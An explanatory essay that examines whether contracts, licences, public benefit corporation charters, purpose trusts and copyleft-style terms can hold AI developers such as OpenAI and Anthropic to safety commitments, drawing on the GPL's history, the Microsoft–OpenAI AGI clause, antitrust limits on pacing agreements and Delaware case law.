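# Can private legal instruments bind AI developers to safety commitments over time?

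## What it means to bind a company by private law

AI developers, the companies that build and sell large AI models, regularly make safety commitments, which are promises to do or not do something in order to limit harm from their systems. Many of these promises appear in a safety framework, a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities trigger which safeguards. Others appear in contracts, licences, the document that sets up the company, or a trust that holds some of its shares. These last four are instruments of private law, through which people and companies take on duties towards one another, rather than rules that a legislature or regulator imposes on everybody. It is still unsettled whether any of these instruments can make a developer keep a commitment once doing so becomes expensive, and there is little direct experience because the arrangements at the leading developers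 have existed in their present form for only a few years.

Copyleft software licensing has a longer record, and its first general-purpose licence appeared in 1989. It uses ordinary copyright law to place a lasting duty on companies for the public's benefit. Anyone may use and change a program, but whoever passes on a copy must pass on the same freedom. Many companies would have preferred to escape that duty, and their attempts have led to disputes we can learn from. The comparison is limited because handing over some files is a much simpler promise than developing AI safely.

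### Why a published promise is not yet an obligation

English and American courts generally do not enforce a bare promise. They look for an agreement between identifiable parties and normally for consideration, meaning something given in exchange. A developer that announces on its website that it will test every model before release has usually made no agreement with anyone and received nothing in return. If it goes back on the announcement, it may lose goodwill, staff or customers, but it has generally not breached a legal duty. But someone who suffered a loss by relying on a promise can sometimes hold the promisor to it, and a misleading statement to consumers or investors may break other laws. A developer can weaken both kinds of claim by announcing its change of mind before acting on it, because they depend on reliance or deception.

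A promise that a company makes to itself is weaker still. A legal duty is normally owed to someone else, who can release the promisor. For example, if A owes B £100, B can forgive the debt. If A and B are the same person, A can forgive the debt whenever A would rather not pay. A safety policy that rests on a board resolution has the same weakness, because the board can repeal it with another resolution. Much of the work of designing a binding commitment is therefore finding someone outside the company's present management who can refuse to release the company. That person also needs a reason to refuse, since a customer who holds a developer's safety promise may well give it up for a discount.

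### Who promises what to whom

In a contract, each side promises the other something, and each can sue if the other fails to deliver. A business customer might pay a developer for access to a model, and the developer might promise to report serious safety incidents to the customer within a set number of days. Other people who would benefit from the reports generally cannot enforce that promise, and the two parties can agree to delete the clause without asking them.

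A licence is an owner's permission to do something the owner could otherwise forbid, and the owner often promises little beyond not suing. The restrictions in a licence fall on the person who receives the permission, so a developer that releases a model under a licence with safety terms restricts its users. A licence can restrict the developer only if the developer needs somebody else's permission, e.g. to use software or data that it does not own.

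A company's charter, which Delaware law calls the certificate of incorporation, sets its purpose, its classes of shares and their voting rights. Most large American companies incorporate in Delaware, so Delaware's rules govern most of what follows. Stockholders are the main holders of rights under a charter. When Anthropic introduced its governance structure in 2023, it pointed out that only stockholders have the right to elect, remove and sue directors. A safety purpose in an ordinary charter therefore creates, at most, a duty that directors owe to the company and its investors, and the investors may gain the most from dropping that purpose.

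A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company with a modified version of the same arrangement. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, its charter must name at least one specific public benefit. The directors must then balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the named benefit. This is not a legal promise to the public, because the same subchapter provides that directors owe no duty to any person on account of that person's interest in the public benefit. A director satisfies the balancing duty towards stockholders by making an informed and disinterested decision, unless it is one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Few decisions would fail that standard. Companies tend to describe the form as a requirement, and the statute does use mandatory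 words, but its practical effect is closer to permitting directors to give weight to safety at some cost to profit. Anthropic acknowledged in 2023 that the form does not make directors directly accountable to anyone other than stockholders.

In a trust, an owner hands property to trustees, who undertake to manage it for other people, the beneficiaries. The beneficiaries can sue the trustees even though they gave nothing in exchange. Because the owner has parted with the property, the owner cannot revoke the trust unless the trust document reserves a power to do so. This makes a trust attractive to a company that wants to bind itself. A purpose trust, such as Anthropic's, exists to pursue a purpose and has no individual beneficiaries who could sue, so the trust document must specify who can enforce it. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), who advised Anthropic on the design, explain in *Anthropic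 Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the trust's terms let the company itself and certain groups of stockholders enforce it.

### How the GPL works

The programmer Richard Stallman started the GNU Project in 1983 to write a complete operating system that everyone would be free to use and change. The GNU Project's *Applying Copyleft To Non-Software Information* traces the idea of copyleft to that effort. The Free Software Foundation, the charity Stallman founded, kept the copyright and attached terms to it rather than put the programs in the public domain. The GNU Project's *What is Copyleft?* explains that a company could take a public domain program, improve it and sell the result on closed terms. People who got the program from that company would not receive the freedom the author meant them to have. The Foundation's first general licence was the *GNU General Public License, version 1* (1989),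 usually shortened to GPL.

The main duty in the GPL concerns source code, the text that programmers write and edit. A compiler turns it into executable code, which a machine can run but a person can hardly read. Someone with only the executable can use the program but cannot realistically change it, so the freedom to modify it is of little use without the source.

Suppose Ana writes a program and releases it under the Free Software Foundation's *GNU General Public License v2.0 or later* (1991), and Bolt, a company that makes internet routers, wants to build a modified copy into its product. Because Ana wrote the program, copyright law forbids everyone else to copy, modify or distribute it without her permission. She needs no agreement with Bolt for this, because the prohibition applies even to companies she has never heard of.

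The licence then lifts the prohibition, subject to certain conditions. Bolt may copy the program, change it and sell routers containing it. When it distributes them, it must keep the legal notices, mark the files it changed, and license the whole derived work to all third parties, at no charge, under the same terms. It must also supply the complete source code with the router or include a written offer, valid for at least three years, to supply it to anyone for no more than the cost of copying. The licence defines source code as "the preferred form of the work for making modifications to it" and adds the scripts that control compilation and installation. Bolt therefore cannot comply by handing over code that is technically readable but practically useless. The duty begins only with distribution, so Bolt owes nobody the source if it runs its modified version privately. A separate licence,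 the GNU Affero GPL, extends the duty to modified versions that a company runs as a service for the public.

Section 5 of version 2 says that Bolt has not signed the licence, but that nothing else gives it permission to modify or distribute the program. In any dispute, either Bolt accepted the licence and has to keep its terms, or it has been copying Ana's work without permission.

Lawyers disagree about whether the GPL is a licence or a contract. Eben Moglen, long the Free Software Foundation's lawyer, held that it is a licence and not a contract, since a licence is a one-sided permission to use another's property. A lawyer's blog post, TechnoLlama's *a licence or a contract*, calls the distinction artificial. The GPL's wording gives some support to each side. Under section 5, users are not required to accept the licence, but distributing the program indicates that they do. The difference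 between a condition and a covenant matters more than the label. A condition limits the permission itself, so breaking it is copyright infringement. A covenant is a promise made alongside the permission, and breaking it is only a breach of contract, usually with weaker consequences.

If Bolt ships routers without the source code or the offer, section 4 automatically ends its permission, and each further router that Bolt sells infringes Ana's copyright. The GNU Project's *A Quick Guide to GPLv3* dates version 3 to June 2007, after a year and a half of public consultation. Under that version, however, a violator who stops gets the permission back provisionally, and keeps it permanently if the copyright holder sends no notice within 60 days of the violation ending.

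Suppose Chen buys one of Bolt's routers and passes a copy of the program to a friend. Under section 6, Chen and the friend each receive a licence directly from Ana, on the same terms that Bolt received. Bolt cannot narrow those terms, and Chen and the friend keep their rights even if Bolt breaches its own licence, as long as they comply with theirs. Ana therefore does not have to rely on Bolt to impose the duty on later recipients. Section 7 covers conflicting obligations, such as a patent settlement that forbids free redistribution. If Bolt cannot honour both the settlement and the licence, it may not distribute the program at all.

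The GNU Project says this is often enough without going to court. When a programmer at a company or university wants to release her improvements and her employer wants to sell them, the employer usually gives in once it learns that they can legally be distributed only as free software. The GNU Project is an interested party and gives no figures, but its reasoning is plausible, because by then the employer has something it wants to ship, and complying is the easiest lawful way to do that.

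The GPL does not restrain Ana, because she owns the copyright and needs nobody's permission. She can sell Bolt a separate licence without the source-code duty. According to section 10 of version 2, the Free Software Foundation sometimes makes exceptions for its own programs. Copyleft binds companies well because the power to waive the duty belongs to someone other than the company that owes it. If one company writes all the code and holds all the rights, its copyleft licence is, for that company, another promise to itself.

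### How OpenAI and Anthropic are arranged

According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints the directors of OpenAI Group PBC, the public benefit corporation that builds and sells the models, and both share the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. When this arrangement took effect in October 2025, the Foundation held about 26% of the company's shares, Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) still described the Foundation as in control in December 2026. But most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a critics' website, counts all but two of the Foundation's eleven directors on both boards.

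Anthropic has no nonprofit above it. It is a public benefit corporation whose stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit, according to its stock-market listing filing, *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (Anthropic, 2026). A purpose trust, the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), elects a majority of its directors through a special class of stock that has no financial value. On most other matters, a company owned by the seven co-founders has 50.1% of the votes. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, notes that the ordinary shares sold to the public can never carry more than 49.9% of the votes combined. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as allowing founders and employees together to overrule the trust. Anthropic has been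 a listed company under this arrangement since it completed its public offering in November 2026 (Anthropic, 2026).

### Four tests for a commitment

How firmly a private legal instrument binds a company depends on whether the duty is enforceable, who has standing to sue, what remedy follows a breach, and whether anyone can change the duty later. A commitment can do well on three of these and still fail on the fourth.

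A commitment is enforceable only if the law recognises it as a duty, such as a contractual promise or a condition on a permission, and its wording lets a judge compare it with what the company did. It is easy to judge whether Bolt met the GPL's source-code duty, because it either supplied the code or did not. A public benefit corporation's balancing duty is also a legal duty, but hardly any conduct clearly breaks it.

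Standing is a person's right to bring a particular claim to court. In Ana's case, the copyright holder has it. It is less clear whether Chen, who wants the source code, has it too. That depends partly on whether he is a third-party beneficiary, someone outside a contract who may enforce it because the parties meant it to benefit him. The problem is worse for safety commitments, because they protect the public at large, and a PBC's directors owe the public no duty that it could sue to enforce.

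Courts can award damages, but these normally compensate a loss that the claimant has already suffered, which suits a late delivery better than the release of a dangerous model. A court can also order a party to stop (an injunction) or to do what it promised (specific performance). Because a breach of the GPL ends the permission it grants, Ana can ask a court to stop Bolt's sales, which is a serious threat to a company with a warehouse full of routers. But an order issued a year after a model's release may come too late to prevent harm.

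Private legal instruments differ in whose consent is needed to change them. The parties to a contract can rewrite it together. In Delaware, a board proposes a change to the charter and the stockholders vote on it. A trust can be changed as its own terms allow. The terms of Anthropic's trust, as Morley and colleagues described them in 2023, let a large enough majority of stockholders amend it without the trustees' agreement. Ana cannot take back the terms on copies that people already hold and use in compliance, but she can publish her next version under different terms. A duty can also drift, coming to require less in practice while its text stays the same, because people interpret it more loosely or no longer check compliance. Rules about amendments don't prevent drift, since it happens without anyone proposing an amendment.

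## Choosing an instrument and finding what gives it force

The GPL binds companies that never signed it, because they want to distribute a program and copyright law forbids that without the owner's permission. If they had no use for the program, or if the licensor did not own it, the licence would have no force. Anyone choosing an instrument for a safety commitment can therefore start by asking what the developer needs, who controls it, and whether whoever controls it would withhold it for the sake of safety.

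A large AI developer needs money, computing capacity, customers, and a lot of text and code that other people wrote. It would also like its rivals to slow down whenever it does.

| Instrument | Source of its force | Who controls that source |
|---|---|---|
| Licence on a published model | Users need the model | The developer, so the licence restrains only users |
| Copyleft licence on training material | The developer needs code and text | Programmers and authors |
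| Contract with an investor or cloud supplier | The developer needs money and computing capacity | The investor or supplier |
| Contract with a customer | The developer needs revenue | The customer |
| Agreement between developers | Each wants the others to hold back | The rivals |
| Charter or published pledge | Usually nothing from outside | The developer's own board and stockholders |

### Licences on published models

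A model's weights are the numbers it acquires in training, and anyone with a copy can run and alter the model on their own computers. Developers who publish weights often attach a licence that forbids certain uses, now usually called a Responsible AI Licence. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (2020) recommended such licences as a legally enforceable way for developers and data suppliers to control how others reuse their work. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2024), in *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption*, traced the idea to 2018 and counted roughly 40,000 software and model repositories using such licences by the end of 2023. Their examples include the language models BLOOM and Meta's LLaMA 2, and the image generator Stable Diffusion. According to *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026), BLOOM's licence prohibits uses such as surveillance,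 disinformation and human rights abuses.

Meta's terms for Llama 2 include an Acceptable Use Policy that prohibits specific high-risk uses. In 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration asked whether openly available models could damage equity in areas such as health care and housing, and Meta cited the policy in its reply (Henderson and Lemley, 2024, *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*). Meta thus used a private licence as part of its answer to a question about public harm. But the policy restricts the people who download Llama and does not limit what Meta can train or release.

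Even as a restraint on users, these licences are hard to police. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (2025) analysed the licences on 1,704,180 models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. It found that developers were still adopting use restrictions on a large scale, but argued that they lacked the tools to track whether users complied. The terms can also disappear when people modify one model to make another. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) lists licence conflicts that can arise this way, such as when someone modifies a model that carries AI-specific restrictions and republishes it under an ordinary licence without them. The GPL avoids this problem by giving every later recipient a licence directly from the original owner, but this works only if the original has an owner.

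### Whether anyone owns the weights

Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, argue that copyright may not protect a model's weights or outputs. Copyright protects creative expression and leaves functional methods free for everyone. Weights are numbers produced by a training procedure, and a court could well regard them as purely functional. Developers mostly disclaim ownership of their models' outputs, and under current law they probably could not own them anyway. Copying uncopyrightable weights requires no permission, so breaking the licence's conditions is not copyright infringement.

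That leaves contract law, which is weaker here. A contract binds only those who agreed to it, so it doesn't bind a stranger who collects model output that a user posted online. Federal copyright law also displaces, or preempts, some state-law claims, and courts in some parts of the United States will not enforce a contract term that forbids copying what copyright leaves free. Henderson and Lemley find little help in the federal statutes on computer misuse and on circumventing digital locks. They consider terms that stop customers from training competing models the weakest, partly because such terms raise problems under competition law.

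They also point out that by December 2024 some developers had suspended accounts, but none had gone to court for damages or an injunction over a breach of its model terms. People were using Stable Diffusion to make sexual images of others without their consent, which its terms would prohibit, but its developer had not sued them. San Francisco's city attorney did sue the operators of websites offering such images, relying on California's business code.

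The lack of lawsuits is weaker evidence than the legal argument. A company with a good claim may still not spend money suing anonymous people who have no assets and have not reduced its sales. Henderson and Lemley answer that the companies are rich and that some lawyers would take the worst cases for free, but the developer would still have to want to sue. The copyright argument is untested, and they say only that weights are "largely" uncopyrightable. A developer might reply that its staff make creative choices when they select data and shape a model's behaviour, but it would then have to show where those choices appear in billions of numbers, which seems difficult.

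This conclusion matters most for weights that anyone can download. When a developer keeps the weights on its own servers, users need continuing access, which the developer can cut off without proving that it owns anything. A negotiated contract with a named company is also legally stronger, at least for promises that have little to do with copying, such as reporting incidents.

Legislation can give licence terms the force that copyright may not. California's AI Transparency Act requires the developers it covers to include a licence term obliging licensees to preserve a model's ability to put hidden identifying marks in its output. A developer that learns a licensee has disabled this feature must revoke the licence within 96 hours. Henderson and Lemley would prefer legislatures to go further and decide for themselves which uses of AI to forbid.

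### Extending copyleft to trained models

Programmers clearly do own code that AI developers use. Public code is a common training material, and much of it is under the GPL. A licence could require anyone who trains a model on the code to publish that model on the same terms. The developer would then need an outsider's permission, as in the original copyleft bargain.

Whether the developer needs the licence depends on copyright law. If training on copied code without permission is infringement, the licence applies. If it is fair use, the American exception that allows some unlicensed copying, the developer can ignore all the programmer's conditions. It is also uncertain whether a model is a derived work of its training data in the GPL's sense. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* describes the application of software licensing patterns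 to models as unsettled.

Programmers might instead try to influence developers through the code their models generate. *On the Possibility of Breaking Copyleft Licenses When Reusing Code* (2025) compared code generated by ChatGPT with existing copyleft programs and found a potential violation in at most 3.35% of cases. Close matches became more likely when the prompt included more of the surrounding code. A programmer could object when someone distributes one of those matches, but that would give her very little influence over the model, let alone over how its developer tests the next one.

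*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) proposes reproducible builds as the successor to copyleft. A software build is reproducible if anyone can compile the same source code into an identical executable, which lets outsiders confirm that a program contains what its publisher claims. An AI equivalent would require the training data, the code and a record of the training procedure.

Either approach would help safety mainly through openness, by letting outside researchers inspect a model and its origins without asking permission. But copyleft would not require a developer to test a model before release, protect it from theft or hold back a dangerous one. It could also make some risks worse, because a developer that has to publish its weights cannot control what people do with them. Henderson and Lemley note that there was no reliable way to prevent harmful modification of openly released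 weights. The developer also could not add use restrictions to compensate, because version 2 of the GPL forbids further restrictions on recipients.

A developer could also avoid the duty by never distributing its model. Many leading developers sell access over the internet and keep the weights, so only a clause like the one in the Affero GPL would apply to them.

A licence on training material could require something more useful for safety, such as outside testing of any model trained on it. But a developer could drop almost any one programmer's code and lose very little, so the owners would need to act together, or a very large owner would need to act for them.

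### Contracts with investors, suppliers and customers

A contract with an investor or a cloud company has a secure source of force, because the investor owns its money and the cloud company controls its data centres. But both can have financial reasons not to use that force. Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI since 2019, according to Fortune (2025), and in October 2025 OpenAI agreed to buy a further $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud business. A supplier with an order that large loses a great deal if its customer slows down. Business customers are freer to insist on safety terms, but developers impose most restrictions on use, including limits on military use, on their customers.

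The best-known clause about advanced AI in these contracts restrained the investor. Under OpenAI's agreements with Microsoft, Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would end once OpenAI achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI). The 2019 contract, which became public during Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's future, defined AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", according to The Verge's *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed*.

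A judge would struggle to apply that definition, since it does not say how to count economically valuable work or how much better than humans a system must be. For years OpenAI alone could decide when the threshold had been reached. Fortune reported that Microsoft worried about a premature declaration, and that observers saw the clause as possible leverage for OpenAI.

The companies then changed the test. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, cites press reports of a 2023 agreement under which OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The new threshold was easier to measure but had little connection with safety, because a system could be dangerous long before it earned that much, and a harmless one might earn more.

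In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI signed a new agreement alongside OpenAI's restructuring, which Microsoft supported. OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would now verify any declaration of AGI. A declaration would have less effect than before, because Microsoft's rights to models and products would last until 2032 and would cover models developed after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails" that the announcement left undefined. If the panel confirmed AGI, Microsoft's exclusivity and OpenAI's revenue-share payments would still end, as would Microsoft's access to confidential research methods if the confirmation came before 2030.

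Microsoft and OpenAI said in a joint statement in February 2026 that those terms, including the definition of AGI and the process for determining it, were unchanged. They amended the agreement two months later. Microsoft (2026) announced that its licence would run to 2032 without exclusivity, and that OpenAI's payments would continue until 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a cap. Willison and Directions on Microsoft (2026) both concluded that the AGI clause was gone. This is an inference, because the companies published a summary rather than the contract, but it is hard to see what a finding of AGI would still change.

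Commercial circumstances adequately explain the change. OpenAI had just agreed a deal with Amazon, which planned to invest $50 billion, and Directions on Microsoft says that Microsoft hinted at a dispute but took no legal action. The amendment let OpenAI sell through any cloud provider and gave Microsoft predictable payments. Both companies gained from deleting the trigger, which had lasted less than seven years, and they needed nobody else's consent. If the clause was ever meant to keep a uniquely powerful technology from serving one company's shareholders, the people it was meant to protect were not parties to the contract.

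### Promising while the promise is cheap

*The Windfall Clause* (2019) proposes that AI firms commit in advance to donate a significant share of any extremely large profits, meaning profits that a firm could not earn without a fundamental, economically transformative breakthrough. Firms would sign before any of them had a serious prospect of such profits, while the commitment still cost little in expected revenue.

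The main aim of a windfall clause is to spread the benefits of AI, but it might also affect safety. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) adds the clause to an earlier mathematical model of a race in which firms can move faster by taking less care. Suppose winning is worth 100 to a firm and losing is worth nothing. If every firm has pledged half its winnings to good causes, the winner keeps 50 and the other 50 goes to good causes whoever wins. A firm that values those donations equally whoever makes them then gains only 50 by winning instead of 100, so it has less to gain from cutting corners.

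The effect weakens as donation enmity increases, which is the model's measure of how much a firm dislikes the money going to good causes. A firm that pledges alone becomes more careful while its rivals do not, and may lose to the least careful of them.

The clause still needs a holder who can enforce it. A published pledge to donate is a bare promise. A signed contract with a charity would be stronger, particularly if the charity gave something in return and its own purposes barred it from releasing the firm. The charity's interest in being paid would also give it a good reason to refuse a release, which few holders of safety promises have. But the charity would be enforcing a payment, and it could do so without asking how carefully the firm had built its models.

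The time when developers can cheaply pledge extreme profits may also be passing. Karpf (2026) noted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic, ahead of its public offering, was promoting a total addressable market of $30 trillion, meaning the sales it could in principle compete for. Investors who buy shares on that basis would count a pledge of extreme profits as a cost.

### Agreements between laboratories

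Developers could instead bind one another. Each can offer the restraint the others want, and each has a commercial reason to complain if a rival cheats. But even modest agreements have proved difficult. *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that the two companies dropped a plan to test each other's models after it reached the contract stage.

Agreements to slow down also face a legal obstacle. American antitrust law prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn the plainest of these, such as price-fixing, without considering the motive. They judge others under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. A pact to release models later looks much like an agreement to restrict output, and safety is an uncertain defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United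 States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected the engineers' argument that their ban on competitive bidding was justified because bidding would lead to dangerous work. An illegal pact would expose its members to lawsuits, and they would have no way to hold each other to it, because courts generally will not enforce an agreement that violates antitrust law.

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026): outside evaluators with employee-like access at each company, limits on the pace of progress agreed among companies in democratic countries, and international coordination. He wrote that some of the coordination between companies would be legally challenging and need government support, and suggested that the government could issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". OpenAI's chief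 executive, Sam Altman, replied that companies did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation to start work, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

Six days after the essay appeared, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in federal court in California on behalf of a proposed nationwide class. Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, that the complaint treats the companies' public replies to Amodei as an agreement to slow down, which would make subscriptions less valuable. The complaint also cites a July 2026 statement, signed by senior employees at several laboratories, about the competitive pressure not to slow down alone. The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow its own work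 for safety but object to the companies agreeing to do so together.

These are allegations, and publicly approving of a rival's essay falls short of a contract. Still, the suit shows that a company can face a claim before it signs anything, and private antitrust plaintiffs can recover three times their losses.

The argument for an antitrust exemption is that careful companies may not slow down at all if slowing alone loses them customers and slowing together gets them sued. Amodei argues that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work without losing commercial advantage. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that some senators tried to put a narrow exemption into the annual defence legislation.

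Opponents doubt both the companies' motives and the need for an antitrust exemption. An agreement on pace could protect the companies now in front, and Karpf observes that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse. Law360 reported that the Trump administration described the companies' efforts as digging a moat (*Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). The article describes the exemption they sought as broad, whereas Amodei had written of a narrow one. Law360 also reported that Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for both regulation and an antitrust shield (*FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*).

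Most of the antitrust specialists on a panel in *AI & Antitrust* (2026), from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from the agencies. Only a few were open to an exemption. One panellist said industries had long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another preferred guidance to legislation because an agency can withdraw it once it is out of date. The same panellist warned that if safety could outweigh lost competition, people would argue that every other social objective could too, and doubted that the 1978 engineers' case allowed safety to be weighed this way.

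Miller, a lawyer, likewise argues in the commentary *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies can work together on safety through existing routes. They can probably share test methods or adopt a common standard through an independent body, especially if each remains free to decide when to release its models. The Justice Department and the FTC are revising their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, last issued in 2000, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

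Even with the panel's preferred solution, guidance does not stop private parties from suing. In a business review letter, the Justice Department tells a company whether it currently intends to challenge a proposed arrangement, but the letter would not have protected anyone from the subscribers' suit. Only legislation could reliably protect against such suits. For now, the instrument that every party has a reason to enforce is the one most likely to be unlawful when the commitment is to slow down.

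### Commitments a developer makes alone

Unilateral commitments are the easiest for a developer to make because they need no counterparty and carry far less antitrust risk. In his September essay, Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting outside evaluators, and the company has since begun working with them. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes this and other measures as voluntary and unilateral steps that Anthropic hopes "to formalize over time". Until it does, Anthropic can end them at any time unless a separate contract or law prevents it. OpenAI's pledge to stop competing with a safety-minded rival that is close to AGI, and to assist it instead, was also made without a counterparty.

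A developer can give such a promise more force by attaching it to something it is about to receive. Investors and donors have the most influence before they hand over their money, when they can make a commitment one of the terms. Musk did not do this when he helped fund OpenAI as a nonprofit. Bloomberg Law's *Musk Says No Contract Dictating His Early Donation to OpenAI* (2026) reported that he acknowledged in court in April 2026 that no contract had set the terms of his donation. He had relied on his understanding of OpenAI's mission and on reading its corporate charter.

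## Writing a duty that a court can test

Even when someone outside a company has the right to enforce its promise and wants to, a judge has to be able to tell whether the company broke it. This is easiest when the company promised to do one particular thing, and much harder when it promised to weigh several things properly. The GPL's main duty is one of the easier ones to judge.

### Handing over the source code

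Under section 3 of version 2, a distributor owes the "complete corresponding machine-readable source code" (SPDX, *GNU General Public License v2.0 only*). The Software Freedom Law Center, which gives legal help to free software projects, explains in its compliance guide that every user who receives the executable is entitled to this code. Suppose Chen asks Bolt for the source of the program in his router. If Bolt sends nothing, the breach is obvious. If Bolt leaves out some files, an engineer can try to compile the rest and show the judge that they do not produce the program in the router. The two sides may argue about borderline files, but the judge does not have to decide whether Bolt acted responsibly.

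TiVo, which began selling digital video recorders in 1999, performed this duty while defeating much of its purpose. Its recorders ran on Linux, an operating system core licensed under version 2 of the GPL, and TiVo released the source code of its modified copy. But the recorders ran only software with a valid digital signature, which only TiVo could produce because it kept the secret key. Owners could read, change and compile the code, but they could not run the result on their recorders.

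The drafters of version 2 had not provided for this. Their definition of source code covers the scripts that control installation. Some programmers argued that this includes signing keys, because installation needs them, but the more common reading is that a key is not a script. A California judge also read version 2 narrowly in December 2025, ruling that it did not require Vizio to make modified software work on its televisions.

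The Free Software Foundation rewrote the duty in version 3. Under section 6, a company that distributes a program in a consumer device must supply "Installation Information" along with the source, including the methods, procedures and authorization keys that someone needs to install and run a modified version on that device. This information must be enough to ensure that the modified program's functioning is not "prevented or interfered with solely because modification has been made". A manufacturer could have gotten around a list of keys and procedures by inventing a lock that used neither, but the required result covers new kinds of locks too.

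The duty covers household products but not equipment that only businesses use, and it does not apply if nobody, including the manufacturer, can change the software. A manufacturer need not provide support or updates for a device that its owner has modified, and it may keep the device off a network that the modification harms. A judge can decide most of these points by looking at the device.

The new wording helps only where copyright owners adopt it. Torvalds objected to the installation rule because he thought manufacturers should be free to decide what their hardware runs. Linux stayed under version 2, so TiVo could keep its lock.

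### Balancing interests

The duty of a public benefit corporation's directors is much harder to test. Section 365(a) of the Delaware Code requires them to manage the company "in a manner that balances" stockholders' returns, the people affected and the public benefit, but it does not specify how much weight to give each. A board that gives safety almost no weight can still say that it balanced the three.

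Section 365(b) then protects any decision that is informed and disinterested, unless no sensible person would approve it. The Delaware Court of Chancery, which hears most of the state's company disputes, applied this protection in July 2026. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* describes the background, and the judge's reasoning is in Cook (2026), in *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.*

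The company, MPower Financing, lends to international students. In January 2025 it needed cash quickly to comply with the terms of its debt. Two investment funds that had already lent it nearly $109 million offered $20 million more if they could convert the old debt into shares at a low price. Their combined stake would rise from about 25% to nearly 85%. Stockholders owning more than half the company objected and asked for a vote. The board didn't hold one, and a committee of three independent directors approved the deal.

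The objecting stockholders sued, and the judge dismissed the case before trial. The stockholders had conceded that the directors were disinterested. Under the ordinary standard, they needed facts suggesting gross negligence, which Delaware courts treat as close to recklessness, to show that the directors were uninformed. They conceded that they had none. The judge left open whether a stricter standard applies when control of a company changes hands. He found that the claim would fail under that standard too, because the complaint only criticised the search for a better price and did not allege that the directors had failed to inform themselves about the other two interests.

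The last part of the test was no easier to fail. The judge treated it as a question of whether the directors had wasted the company's assets, meaning that the company received essentially nothing for what it gave, but MPower had received the money it needed.

The stockholders also argued that the committee had not balanced anything, pointing out that there was no record of it doing so. The judge called this argument conclusory and noted that it was not in their complaint. The stockholders had not used their right to inspect the company's records before suing.

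In a similar claim against an AI developer, directors who read a safety report before approving a release would probably count as informed, even if the report was alarming and they gave it little weight. A release that brings in revenue is not waste either. The stockholders would have a better case if the board had asked for no information about the risks, but a well-advised board would not make that mistake.

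Delaware law lets a company adopt stricter terms. Under section 365(c), if directors have no conflict of interest, their failure to balance interests does not count as bad faith or disloyalty for the purpose of personal liability, "unless the certificate of incorporation so provides". A charter could therefore remove that protection. Section 366(c) also allows a charter or bylaws to require periodic certification by an outside body of how well the company promotes its public benefit. A judge can easily tell whether the company obtained a certificate.

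### Where safety promises leave discretion

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states the company's public benefit as the "responsible development" and upkeep of advanced AI for humanity's "long-term benefit". The words "responsible" and "long-term benefit" leave nearly everything to the directors' judgment. They could stop training a model because they thought it irresponsible to continue, or continue because they thought humanity would benefit from a careful developer staying in the lead. The stated benefit also includes developing advanced AI, so it gives directors a reason to build as well as to be careful.

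OpenAI's 2018 Charter, a published statement of principles rather than a certificate of incorporation, contains a more specific promise. If "a value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, OpenAI commits to "stop competing with and start assisting this project". A judge could check whether OpenAI had stopped competing, but the promise does not say who decides whether a rival is value-aligned or close to building AGI. The Charter leaves the details to "case-by-case agreements" and says that a typical trigger "might be" a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Two forecasters can disagree widely about such a chance, and the Charter does not say whose forecast counts.

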